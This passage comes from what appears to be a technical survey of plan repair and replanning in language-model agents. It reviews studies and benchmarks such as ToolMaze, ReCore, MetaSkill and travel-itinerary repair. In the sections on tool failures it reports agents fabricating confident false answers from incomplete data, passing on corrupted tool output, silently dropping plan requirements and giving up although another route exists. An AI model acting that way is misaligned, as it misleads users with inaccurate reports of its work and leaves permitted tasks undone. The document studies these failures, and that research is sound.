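| Written plan | In a block of text in the model's input | A fixed interval or the model's own judgement | The old plan and recent events | Nothing, since the new text replaces the old |
| Splitting a step that fails | In a tree of tasks and subtasks | A failed step | The failed step | The program reopens only that step |
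| Model with a planner and validator | In a formal description and a plan, both stored by the program | An error from the planner or validator | The description, the plan and the errors | Nothing, unless a routine edits the plan directly |

### Acting without a separate plan

ReAct, an early design by Yao and colleagues, works one action at a time and prompts the model to reason in words before each action. If the workshop organiser's model writes that it will order refreshments once it has a room, that remark is the only record of a plan. The model may later follow the remark, contradict it or fail to take it into account.

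A ReAct agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next, so it can respond to a failed step immediately. But it has no separate plan to repair and no list showing which steps it has abandoned. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) calls ReAct an "always-plan" strategy because the model reasons afresh at every step.

### A written plan, and how often to rewrite it

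Paglieri and colleagues built an agent with a written plan. Before naming each action, the model can write a new plan in a marked block. The program keeps the latest plan and at most 16 recent observations in the model's input, and removes the previous plan. The model can read the old plan while it writes the new one, so it can copy steps across. However, it cannot edit a single step in place, and it is not instructed to preserve the others.

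To find out how often such an agent should plan, Paglieri and colleagues tested Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B in two simulated environments. In Crafter, a survival game, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. In the second, the agent searches a network of points for a target but sees only nearby points. The model played 100 games in each environment at each planning frequency tested, from never to every step. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose for itself when to plan in Crafter.

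| Model | When it plans | Average reward in Crafter | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, trained | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and lost most of the improvement. In the network searches, the agent was also most successful when it planned at intermediate frequencies. The researchers counted how often it returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, which they attribute to it continually changing its plan. An agent that never planned also backtracked often, so having a plan reduced backtracking as long as the agent did not rewrite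 it too often.

Changing plans may not explain the whole effect. Frequent planning also produces more text, and Paglieri and colleagues suggest that long inputs distract the model from important information. In Crafter, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did markedly worse when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its own reasoning. In the network searches, the same model did best when it either never planned or planned every 16 steps, which usually meant making a single plan at the start. The result favoring a four-step interval therefore comes from one model in one game. The games paused while the agent planned, as FF-Replan's competition server did, so the scores don't reflect any harm from delay.

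Telling the models to plan only when necessary didn't work, because they tended to plan either always or never. The researchers therefore trained the small model in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the 70B model, then learned from its own results through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Without the first stage, the model that could plan scored lower after reinforcement learning than one that never planned (0.210 compared with 0.274).

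Even the trained agent often dropped its plans. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced 41% for a good reason, such as the appearance of a monster. If no plan falls in both groups, about 39% were neither completed in that time nor replaced for a good reason. That share may be higher, because GPT-5 mini was told to count finishing the old plan as a good reason for a new one, so some plans may be in both groups.

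### Splitting a step only after it fails

An agent using ADaPT (Prasad et al., 2023) first attempts the task directly, without a detailed plan. If it fails, a language model splits the task into subtasks, and the agent attempts each one the same way. The result is a tree like those in HTN planning, except that the model generates the splits as they are needed.

This design protects finished work because the program reopens only the task that failed. But the new subtasks may not fit the rest of the tree. For example, if the organiser splits "get a room" into new subtasks and ends up with room B, a sibling task that orders refreshments for room A is now wrong.

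*SAGE* (2026), a planner for agents that act in physical surroundings, repairs the failed subgoal and checks plans with a simple rule-based program. Its plans consist of actions such as moving to an object, finding it, picking it up and opening it. The program simulates the plan using five kinds of fact ("arrived", "found", "holding", "opened" and "on") and tests whether each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. Running this check on the whole plan would show whether repairing one subgoal had broken a later action. The system needs neither a classical planner nor a full PDDL model, but its five kinds of fact limit it to physical errors and couldn't represent, for example, that a speaker has bought a ticket for Tuesday.

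### A model with a planner and a validator

A language model can also leave the planning to a classical planner. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models translate a request into PDDL, the planner Fast Downward looks for a plan, and a separate validator program checks whether the plan reaches the goal. The system stores the PDDL description, the current plan, the errors so far and a list of recent repairs. If the plan isn't valid, a model called the orchestrator uses this information to pick one of 21 routines to run next. The loop continues until the validator accepts a plan or the system reaches the ten-round limit.

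Most of the routines ask a language model to correct the PDDL, for example by adding a missing fact about the initial state. Five are deterministic, which means that they follow fixed rules and use no language model. They work on the plan itself:

| Routine | What it does | Possible use in the workshop plan |
|---|---|---|
| Variable swapper | Tries different arrangements of an action's arguments until the validator accepts one | Corrects "move the projector from room B to the store" to "from the store to room B" |
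| Action reorderer | Shifts or swaps actions that are out of order | Puts the reservation before the refreshments |
| Redundancy stripper | Removes duplicates, actions that undo earlier ones and actions that don't help reach the goal | Removes a second projector hire |
| Plan truncator | Simulates the plan and cuts everything after the goal is first reached | Removes extra steps at the end |
| Subplan filler | Calls Fast Downward to connect two valid parts of a plan, or to plan from scratch if no part is valid | Adds a missing reservation |

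The first four routines can only rearrange, correct or delete what is already in the plan, so the result tends to stay close to the original. They can still remove something people want. If the formal goal covers the room, the refreshments and the guests but omits the badges, the redundancy stripper may delete the badge-printing step as useless, and the validator would accept the shorter plan.

These routines repair candidate plans before execution and don't respond to steps that fail during it. Mangannavar and colleagues adapted them from *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), which used a planner to complete model-written plans to judge their quality, "and not as a repair strategy". It is unclear how much the five routines contribute, because Mangannavar and colleagues report no test without the deterministic ones. A small trained orchestrator solved 94.9% of problems in PlanBench,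 a collection of planning tests, compared with 91.6% when GPT-5-mini chose the routines, but both could use all 21 routines.

When a routine corrects the PDDL instead of the plan, the system runs Fast Downward again on the corrected description. Nothing makes the planner stay close to the previous plan, so correcting one fact may produce a completely different plan. Saetti and Scala's translation could make the planner favor keeping its old actions.

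Repeatedly correcting the description can make many more problems solvable. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), one model writes the PDDL and another revises it after each error report from the solver. The share of problems solved rose from 46.2% to 63.5% after two revisions and 70.8% after five. The paper tracks six kinds of error, including "goal/constraint drift", a mismatch with the task's goals or constraints. An agent can drop a requirement this way without deleting a step from a plan.

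### Finding the core of a failure

A failure may become visible far from its cause. If the venue never stored the reservation it confirmed, the agent may not notice until the caterer finds the door locked. Tewari's footprint extends only forward from a broken action, but the agent also has to trace the problem back from the caterer to the reservation.

*Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, 2027) proposes ReCore, a method for choosing what to repair. ReCore represents a failed run as a graph with a node for each decision and a link for each dependency. Each node has an error score that measures how far its result is from what it should be. Links can be wrong too, for instance when a decision relies on an outdated observation. ReCore looks for a small connected group of nodes, the core, whose correction would do most to stop errors from spreading.

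Song and Cai model the spread with four numbers. L_X is how strongly errors in nodes carry over to nodes in the next round, and M_A is the same for links. L_A is how strongly errors in links affect nodes, and M_X how strongly errors in nodes affect links. Together they give a growth factor, known in mathematics as the spectral radius:

ρ = (L_X + M_A + √((L_X − M_A)² + 4 × L_A × M_X)) / 2

Errors tend to grow if ρ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose L_X is 0.9 and M_A is 0.5, so each kind of error would fade on its own. If L_A is 0.4 and M_X is 0.5, ρ is about 1.19, and the two kinds of error keep each other growing.

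The ideal core is the connected group, up to a maximum size, that leaves the lowest ρ after correction. Testing every group would take too long, so ReCore builds several candidates step by step:

1. It scores each node by its error, the density of links around it and κ, an estimate of how strongly node and link errors reinforce each other there. The six highest-scoring nodes each start a candidate core.
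2. It repeatedly adds the neighbouring node u with the largest value of 1.2 × e(u) × (1 + κ(u)) + 1.5 × Δρ − 0.1 × c. Here e(u) is the node's error, Δρ is the further reduction in the growth factor, and c is a charge that rises with the number of links between u and the core. It stops when the best neighbour no longer reduces ρ or the core has 20 nodes.
3. It removes any node that turns out not to reduce ρ.
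4. For each candidate, it adds up e × (1 + κ) over the nodes, multiplies the sum by the total reduction in ρ, and divides by one more than the number of nodes. The candidate with the highest result becomes the core.

A language model then receives only the core and the links around it and identifies the decision that caused the failure. The rest of the graph stays unchanged.

The main test used 50 artificial graphs with an average of 25.7 nodes. Song and Cai simulated the corrections, so no agent rewrote a plan or repeated an action. They set the selected nodes' errors to zero and calculated how the remaining errors would spread.

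| Nodes repaired | Average number | Reduction in ρ | Error after 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node with the largest error | 1.0 | 0.22 | 185.2 |
| The five nodes with the largest errors | 5.0 | 1.08 | 107.6 |
| All nodes within two links of the largest error | 18.3 | 1.81 | 92.8 |
| Nodes found by following errors downstream | 7.3 | 1.26 | 61.1 |
| ReCore's selection | 8.3 | 1.95 | 6.3 |
| The nodes that were actually corrupted | 8.1 | 1.32 | 0.0 |

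ReCore left far less error than the other practical methods. The growth factor ρ is an imperfect guide, since repairing exactly the corrupted nodes (last row) removed all the error but reduced ρ less than ReCore did. Song and Cai also had to estimate ρ from the shape of the graph and the error scores, using constants they chose themselves.

A small selection also made it easier for language models to find the cause. GPT-4o-mini named the right node in 50% of cases when it received ReCore's selection and in 24% when it received the whole graph, which took more than twice as many tokens. In a separate comparison on 200 cases, ReCore and a model given the whole plan both repaired the cause 62.5% of the time, but the whole plan took more than seven times as many tokens. A much simpler rule, selecting the three nodes with the largest errors, repaired the cause 62% of the time with less than half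 of ReCore's tokens, but it reduced later errors by only 47%, compared with 60% for ReCore.

Real agents rarely have an error score for every decision. Song and Cai therefore also tested ReCore on 30 logs without such scores, taken from failed runs by teams of language-model agents. It selected an average of only 2.1 steps per log, and these included the mistaken step in 80% of the logs. This is better evidence that the method can locate mistakes in practice, but the test didn't include repairing them.

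### Repairing a step or changing the method

Even correctly diagnosing one step may not be enough if the agent's whole approach is wrong. *MetaSkill* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a library of 26 general problem-solving methods and distinguishes repairs within a method from switching to another. One method is to estimate a disturbance, remove it and study what remains. To find moving objects in a video, for example, the agent estimates the camera's motion, compensates for it and treats any remaining motion as the objects' own.

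The agent makes a local repair when a check fails because of a missing input, a wrong setting, an unsuitable tool or a misunderstanding of an object's role in the task. For example, if the estimate of the camera's motion is unreliable, the agent can sample the video differently or use another estimator. It keeps the results that are still valid and rechecks or recomputes those that depended on the bad estimate.

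The agent considers switching methods if the conditions for using the current one can't be met, if one of the method's stated exclusions applies, or if its checks and repairs can't settle the question. In the video example, the remaining motion might fit both a moving object and an error in the compensation. The agent then records the assumption that failed, the repairs it tried and the evidence it lacks, and compares other methods. It might choose one that tests rival explanations against each other. The sampled frames remain usable, but the agent has to reassess every conclusion that relied on the compensation. By default, the program allows one change of method and one targeted repair after a failed review.

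HTN repair has the same two levels, but an HTN planner changes the method for a larger task only when it runs out of ways to split the smaller one. In MetaSkill, the language model judges when a method has stopped working, so it may abandon a sound method too early or keep repairing a bad one.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 89 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that gives the agent written procedures to use. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the full system solved 65.17% of the tasks. A version that could repair plans locally but not switch methods solved 4.5 percentage points fewer. The difference is only four tasks, so it is weak evidence that switching helps. A version with general planning, checking and repair but no library of methods solved 57.30%.

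### What a rewritten plan can lose

Suppose the organiser's plan is a prose list of six steps. Room A becomes unavailable, and the program prompts the model to repair the plan. The model omits confirming the speaker and returns the other five steps: reserve room B, order refreshments there, send invitations, hire a projector and print badges. The program accepts any list the model returns, without checking for dropped steps. If it then removes the old list from the model's input, as in Paglieri and colleagues' agent, the model may have no later chance to detect the omission.

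A program that compared the two lists word by word would detect that the step of confirming the speaker is missing, but it would also report every step the model had merely reworded. It couldn't identify which changes were needed because the room was lost. With recorded dependencies, it could determine that confirming the speaker doesn't depend on the reservation, so moving to room B is no reason to drop that step. It could then restore the step or prompt the model to justify the omission.

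Without recorded dependencies, an agent can also attempt a step that is no longer possible or never was. In one Crafter game, Paglieri and colleagues' trained agent planned to make an iron pickaxe and noted that this required a furnace. It collected the iron, then tried to make the pickaxe without ensuring it had access to a furnace. The requirement was in the text of the plan, but no program had linked it to the action.

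MetaSkill keeps a partial record of this kind. When the agent checks a result, the program stores a fingerprint of each file involved, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If a file changes later, the program cancels the check, even if the model hasn't noticed the change. This works for dependencies between files. The library describes other dependencies in prose, which the model has to interpret. Neither record would include a speaker's reliance on a Tuesday date unless somebody had told the agent about it.

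## How well language-model agents recover from failed steps

An agent may fail to notice a broken step or respond to it badly, regardless of how it stores its plan. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving agents tasks that need several tools and deliberately making one tool fail. These tests mostly measure whether the agent still finishes the task, not how much of its original plan it keeps.

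### ToolMaze

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) presents ToolMaze, one of the most detailed of these tests, and reports its scores. ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools for purposes such as travel, shopping and finance, and 400 tasks, 100 at each of four levels. At level 1, the task is a single chain of steps and no tool has a substitute. At level 2, the agent can replace one tool with another or with a short series of tools. At level 3, it can replace one series of tools with another. Level 4 combines several such choices in one longer task.

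The failures vary in whether they are announced and how long they last. An announced failure returns an error message, while a silent one returns a normal-looking answer with wrong content, such as a negative price or the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. A passing failure affects only the first call, so a retry works, but a permanent one lasts for the rest of the task, so the agent has to find another route or, at level 1, stop and report the problem. If a step has several possible tools, the failure affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

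Zhu and colleagues use three measures:

- The success rate is the share of all runs in which the agent completes the task, or stops correctly if the task has become impossible.
- The recovery rate covers only the runs in which the agent met the failure. It is the share in which the agent made a successful retry, took another route or stopped for good reason, whether or not it later completed the task.
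- The recovery cost of a successful run is 1 − c*/c, where c is the number of tool calls the agent made from the failure onwards and c* is the fewest it could have made. An agent that makes eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5. A failed run always has a cost of 1.

Zhu and colleagues interpret a high recovery cost as a sign of many unnecessary calls, but an agent that gives up immediately also scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average cost of 91% under silent passing failures, mostly because it failed 94% of its runs.

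| Model and prompt | No failure | Announced, passing | Announced, permanent | Silent, passing | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | – | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | – | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
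| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warned | – | 71.3 | 46.8 | 25.5 | 19.8 |

*Success rates in percent, June 2026.*

Success also depended on the structure of the task. With announced permanent failures, the unwarned Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 55% of level 2 tasks, where it needed only a simple substitution, but in 23% at level 3 and 24% at level 4. It succeeded in just 6% of level 1 tasks, where the right response was to stop. The standard prompt told the agent to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping, so the low score may reflect the instructions as much as the model.

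### What a warning changed

The rows marked "warned" come from a second prompt, which warned the agent that tools might fail or return unexpected data and that other combinations of tools might work. It also told the agent to check whether results made sense, and to stop and report the problem if nothing worked. All nine models scored better overall with this prompt. At level 1, Gemini's success under announced permanent failures rose from 9% to 60%, probably in part because this prompt allowed it to stop.

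According to their description, Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with a failure. The test therefore can't show whether warned agents would also distrust correct results and so retry or abandon steps that had worked.

Other advice has helped less. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder for agents that edited files and issues in GitLab, a software-development platform. In the three main comparisons, dated November 2026, advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0 and +1.06 percentage points, but missing results left the last two inconclusive. On six related tasks, a revised policy succeeded in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. The revised policy also helped the older model GPT-4o mini, while the models Sol and Claude already completed the recoverable cases.

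### Recovery and model size

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the success rate without failures rose by an average of 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88. Based on the ratio of these figures, they claim that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly than basic task success.

Six models are too few to establish such a ratio, and they differ in more than size. Three are Qwen models with 27 billion to 397 billion parameters, yet their success rates without failures were all between 41.5% and 42.3% with the standard prompt. The upward trend therefore depends on comparing models from different developers, whose training may matter more than their size.

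### Trusting, repeating and giving up

The most common problem in ToolMaze was that agents trusted corrupted output. Even with the warning, the average recovery rate was 81% for announced temporary failures but only 28% for silent ones. For permanent failures, it was 38% when they were announced and 18% when they were silent. One agent used a corrupted cryptocurrency price to value a portfolio. Another recognised that the data was corrupt but passed it to the next tool anyway.

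The instructions for generating these silent failures required errors that common sense could detect. A false confirmation for the workshop's room A would be harder to spot, because nothing in it would look wrong.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four models with real files, databases and a local web server. Their 2,100 runs, dated November 2026, included some in which a tool returned only part of the data. In one run, the agent added up half of a company's sales records and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

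| Fault | Correct answer | False answer | Reported failure or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Agents can also repeat a failed call when they should try something else. In ToolMaze, one agent kept calling a weather tool that had failed permanently and never tried the other routes. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times under lasting faults gave a correct answer in 10.9% of runs. They gave false answers in 7%, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. However, a refusal prompts retries and is hard to mistake for data, whereas incomplete data looks like success and gives the agent no reason to try again. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that retrying itself prevents false answers.

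In the third pattern, the agent stops although another route exists. When its source of price quotes failed, one ToolMaze agent gave up on a financial task without trying the alternative source. Kaynar and colleagues designed every task with an alternative route, yet 78.1% of the runs with a permission error ended without a result. Stopping is still safer for the user than a confident false answer.

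A second, stronger model monitored the agent, and program code compared the agent's final answer with the tools' outputs. These additions raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. The code can't catch every error of this kind. For example, recalculating the revenue from the records the agent had retrieved would also give $32,000.

In *STT-Arena*, the world changes during the task even if every tool works. For example, the price of a flight may rise after the agent has chosen it. Hui, Xu and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the 227 tasks. Agents often kept acting on outdated information. They also misread causes, for example by treating a legal restriction as a technical fault. Others revised the plan correctly but didn't check whether the result met the goal. They might, for example, reassign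 some resources without noticing that these were too few.

Counts of such patterns need some caution. When Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort 216 runs by type of behaviour, the models agreed on only 67% of the runs. They agreed on 94% when deciding just whether the answer was correct, false or an honest failure.

### Planned alternatives and lucky retries

A program can repeat a failed call without any planning. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a Google plug-in that retries a failed tool up to three times. This plug-in would recover from every announced temporary failure in ToolMaze, because the second call always works. Recovery from those failures is therefore poor evidence that an agent can find another route. Permanent failures at levels 2 to 4 are a better test, because retrying does not help.

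If failures clear at random, luck affects the score even more. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore decide in advance which response each task requires. In one kind of task, the original tool stays usable, so retrying can work. In another, they block one route for the whole task, so the agent has to switch to a different one. In a third, they block every route, and the agent should stop.

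| Test | Does repeating the failed call work? | When does the agent need another route? | Does correct stopping count as success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, June 2026 | Always for passing failures, never for permanent ones | Permanent failures at levels 2 to 4 | Yes, at level 1 |
| Kaynar and colleagues, November 2026 | Half the time for passing faults, never for lasting ones | Lasting faults | No, but it counts separately from false answers |
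| Bench2Robust, August 2026 | Often for random failures, never for blocked tools | When one of several equivalent routes is blocked | No |
| STT-Arena, May 2026 | The original plan fails by design | In all solvable tasks | Yes, in impossible tasks |

An agent that switches tools may have found the new one by trial and error. ToolMaze could help detect this because it lists every valid route and the fewest calls needed. But researchers would have to look at recovery cost for successful runs only, since failed runs dominate the averages.

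In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that random tool failures lowered performance in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The conditions were harsh, since up to 40% of calls to working tools could fail. On retail tasks, a small model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded 64.3% of the time without failures and 20.1% with them. Giving the model a list of substitute tools, rules for recovery and statistics on which failures had proved recoverable raised its success rate with failures to 36.9%, without further training.

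ToolMaze, STT-Arena and Bench2Robust predate September 2026, so they include no models released since then. Kaynar and colleagues used a model released since then, Claude Opus 5.5, but only to grade answers. These results may therefore understate how well the newest agents recover.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A mistake can also affect later steps simply by staying in the agent's record. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025) studied this with a task that required no planning. The model received a list that gave each word a number. In each turn, it looked up one word and added its number to a running total.

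If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, the number of steps it can complete without a mistake, with probability s, is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy at each step would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps.

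Part of the decline came from the growing length of the input. To separate this from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still did worse after a faulty one. But Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

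Removing the history also reduced the effect in models that did not reason first. Such an agent may therefore benefit from starting a fresh record after a failure, though it would still need to track what it had done and promised.

The effect depends on the task and the model. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) reports that models kept a counter correctly but failed on the running sum, because the counter only went up by one at each step. *Pigeonholing* (June 2026) tested models on spatial-reasoning problems with and without two wrong answers in the history. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between accuracy in the two conditions was only 0.13, so its accuracy on a problem without the wrong answers was a weak predictor of its accuracy with them. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

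### When to stop checking and repairing

Many agents check a plan and repair it repeatedly until the check passes. If the checks and repairs are unreliable, this can turn a good plan into a bad one. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a rule for when to stop. Let b be the probability that the current plan is good, α the probability that a repair fixes a bad plan, and β the probability that it breaks a good one. One more repair changes the probability of having a good plan by

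(1 − b) × α − b × β

The agent should therefore repair the plan only if b is below α / (α + β). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, this threshold is 0.75. A repair then raises the probability by 0.2 if b is 0.5 but lowers it by 0.12 if b is 0.9.

The agent estimates b by checking the same plan several times. Suppose 70% of its first plans are good, and good plans pass a check 80% of the time and bad plans 40% of the time. If the plan passes six of eight checks, the probability that it is good rises to about 94%, so the agent should stop. If it passes only four, the probability falls to about 32%, and the agent should try a repair.

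In July 2026, Wu and colleagues tested the stopping rule on solutions to maths problems, computer code and tool calls. In one test, they gave a small model 500 school maths problems and a deliberately unsuitable repair prompt. Five rounds of repair reduced the share of correct final solutions from 70.0% to 11.6%. The rule achieved 72.2%, but its lead over no repair was within the margin of error. In a more favourable setting, five rounds raised the share from 74.0% to 87.5% and the rule achieved 84.5%, so no fixed number of rounds would have suited both settings.

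Bad repairs can lower accuracy even when the checker is good. Five rounds of repair with a much more reliable checker still reduced the share of correct maths solutions from 72.7% to 9.7%. The stopping rule can also fail if the checker is bad. When the checker approved good solutions only three percentage points more often than bad ones, 22.3% of solutions were correct under the rule, compared with 80.3% without repair.

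For such cases, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the current plan unless a new one passes at least five more of the eight checks. This left 79.3% correct. However, the margin protects a plan only against unreliable checks and is the same no matter who relies on the plan. A room B plan that passed all eight checks could replace a room A plan that passed three, even if the display was already on its way to room A.

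## Repair and replanning compared in language-model agents

Unlike ToolMaze and similar tests, some studies of travel planning measure both whether the agent succeeds and how it changes the old plan. A traveller who has accepted an itinerary usually wants to keep most of it.

### Three ways to revise a trip

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared three methods on the same 700 cases. Each case includes a traveller's request, an itinerary the traveller has accepted, and one or more flights, hotels or attractions that are no longer available. Of the 500 cases with one unavailable item, 375 have a solution. In the other 125, the traveller insists on the hotel that is no longer available, so the right response is to report that no valid plan exists. In the remaining 200 cases, two or three items become unavailable at once, and all 200 have a solution.

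The first method replans from scratch. A language model reads the request and lists the requirements in a fixed format, and Z3, a program that solves constraint problems, builds a complete itinerary from them. The second method uses no language model. It is IPyHOPPER, the hierarchical repair system that replaces part of a plan and simulates the rest. The third is a language-model editor based on iTIMO, a dataset of modified itineraries. It adds, replaces or deletes single items in the old itinerary and has a limited number of rounds to correct itself.

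| Method and language model | Single loss: success | Single loss: plan kept | Single loss: edits | Several losses: success | Several losses: plan kept | Several losses: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 65.4% | 6.6 | 93.0% | 57.3% | 9.1 |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 65.3% | 6.6 | 85.5% | 57.0% | 9.1 |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 65.4% | 6.6 | 84.0% | 57.1% | 9.0 |
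| Hierarchical repair, none | 96.8% | 92.7% | 1.0 | 89.0% | 86.7% | 2.2 |
| Editor, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 92.6% | 1.0 | 67.0% | 86.2% | 2.1 |
| Editor, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 92.3% | 1.0 | 75.5% | 86.7% | 2.2 |
| Editor, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 92.0% | 1.0 | 67.0% | 86.4% | 2.2 |

*September 2026. Success includes correctly reporting that no plan exists. "Plan kept" is the share of the old itinerary's slots, such as the hotel in one city or the attractions on one day, whose contents stay the same. It and the number of edits cover successful revisions only.*

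When one item was lost, replanning with Gemini found a valid trip in 485 cases and repair in 484, but repair changed less of the trip. In Tewari's threshold model, even a small penalty for changes would therefore make repair the better choice. When several items were lost, replanning succeeded four percentage points more often but changed about four times as many items.

The replanner's success depended on which language model it used, even though the same solver did the planning each time. With DeepSeek, the replanner found 338 valid itineraries but recognised only 85 of the 125 impossible requests. The editor with DeepSeek found 318 valid itineraries and recognised all 125 impossible requests, so it scored higher overall.

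### What the edit counts reveal

The local repairs changed only what was lost. IPyHOPPER made exactly one edit after each single loss. After several losses it averaged 2.23 edits, which equals the average number of lost items in the cases it solved. The same is true of the editor with all three models. Because every lost item forces at least one edit, the averages could not be equal if any repair had made extra edits.

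IPyHOPPER and replanning with Gemini both solved 346 of the single-loss cases. One edit was enough in each of these cases, but Gemini made 6.8 on average. Tewari cites a similar gap from Fox and colleagues' tests of classical planners on a delivery problem, where repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the plan's first step and replanning changed 66.0%.

The edit counts also show that the test was easy for repair. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a replacement flight that arrives too late for a planned visit, so the visit has to change too. None of IPyHOPPER's successful repairs involved such a knock-on change. Their version of IPyHOPPER looked for substitutes only in the slots that had lost something, which suits failures that don't affect other parts of the plan. The 93% figure may therefore be too high for plans with many dependencies, such as a workshop where losing the room also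 affects the refreshments and invitations.

The two methods often failed on different cases. An agent that tried IPyHOPPER first, and replanned with Gemini only when IPyHOPPER produced no valid repair, would have solved all but two of the 375 solvable single-loss cases and all but three of the 200 others. It would have replanned in only 16 cases in the first group and 22 in the second, so most travellers would have kept most of their trip. The agent would need a way to check whether a repair was valid, and some repairs might take a long time.

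| Method | Tokens per case: single loss | Tokens per case: several losses | Median seconds: single loss | Median seconds: several losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 938–1,369 | 1,086–1,594 | 2.0–3.9 | 2.6–4.5 |
| Hierarchical repair | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Editor | 19,486–24,205 | 34,843–67,631 | 8.3–17.2 | 12.3–30.8 |

*Ranges cover the three language models.*

IPyHOPPER's median time was 2.3 seconds, but it reached the 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several losses, which raised its average to 20.2 seconds. The editor used far more tokens than the replanner, even though it changed very little.

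### Why this doesn't settle the question

The replanner tried up to 25 combinations of flights, hotels and attractions, with no preference for those already in the traveller's itinerary. A solver that penalises each change, like Saetti and Scala's, could search the whole problem and still return a similar trip. The gap between 65% and 93% therefore reflects the lack of such a preference as well as the decision to start from scratch.

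The results also don't show how well a language model repairs plans, because the most successful repairer didn't use one. The replanner and the editor used the same three language models, but the replanner's model only had to read the request, while the editor's model had to choose every change. Gemini succeeded on 96.0% of solvable single-loss cases with the solver and 83.7% as an editor, but this is partly a comparison between a solver and a language model.

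Scoring stability only on successes could also overstate the stability of a method that fails on hard cases. The editor with Gemini solved 46 of the 50 cases that lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of the 50 that also lost an attraction, so fewer of the harder cases count towards its average. This doesn't explain the gap between replanning and IPyHOPPER, however. On the 167 cases with several losses that both solved, replanning kept 57.3% of the plan and IPyHOPPER kept 86.8%, almost the same as their overall averages.

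Yuan and colleagues call the unchanged slots "accepted commitments" but count every slot equally, so a prepaid hotel where a friend is also staying counts the same as a rental car the traveller could cancel for free.

### One model, two kinds of revision

A fairer test would use the same language model and the same broken plans for both methods, instructing the model either to repair the old plan or to start again without seeing it. Some studies come closer to this. *SAGE*, the planner that checks physical actions with a rule-based program, rewrites only the remaining steps of the subgoal that failed. It recovered from deliberately introduced failures as often as full replanning did, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer language-model calls.

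*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about which works better. In its experiment, GPT-5.4 gave feedback on 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had written for maths and information-retrieval tasks. The feedback covered either the whole plan or a part that GPT-5.4 had selected as faulty. Feedback on the whole plan led to better revisions. According to the paper, this was because GPT-5.4 often selected or described the faulty part badly, and because many plans had faults throughout.

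These results are compatible because they involve different kinds of failure. When researchers introduce a failure at one step of a plan, SAGE's program can identify which subgoal it interrupted. GPT-3.5's plans were faulty from the start, so the rest of the plan was often not sound enough to preserve.

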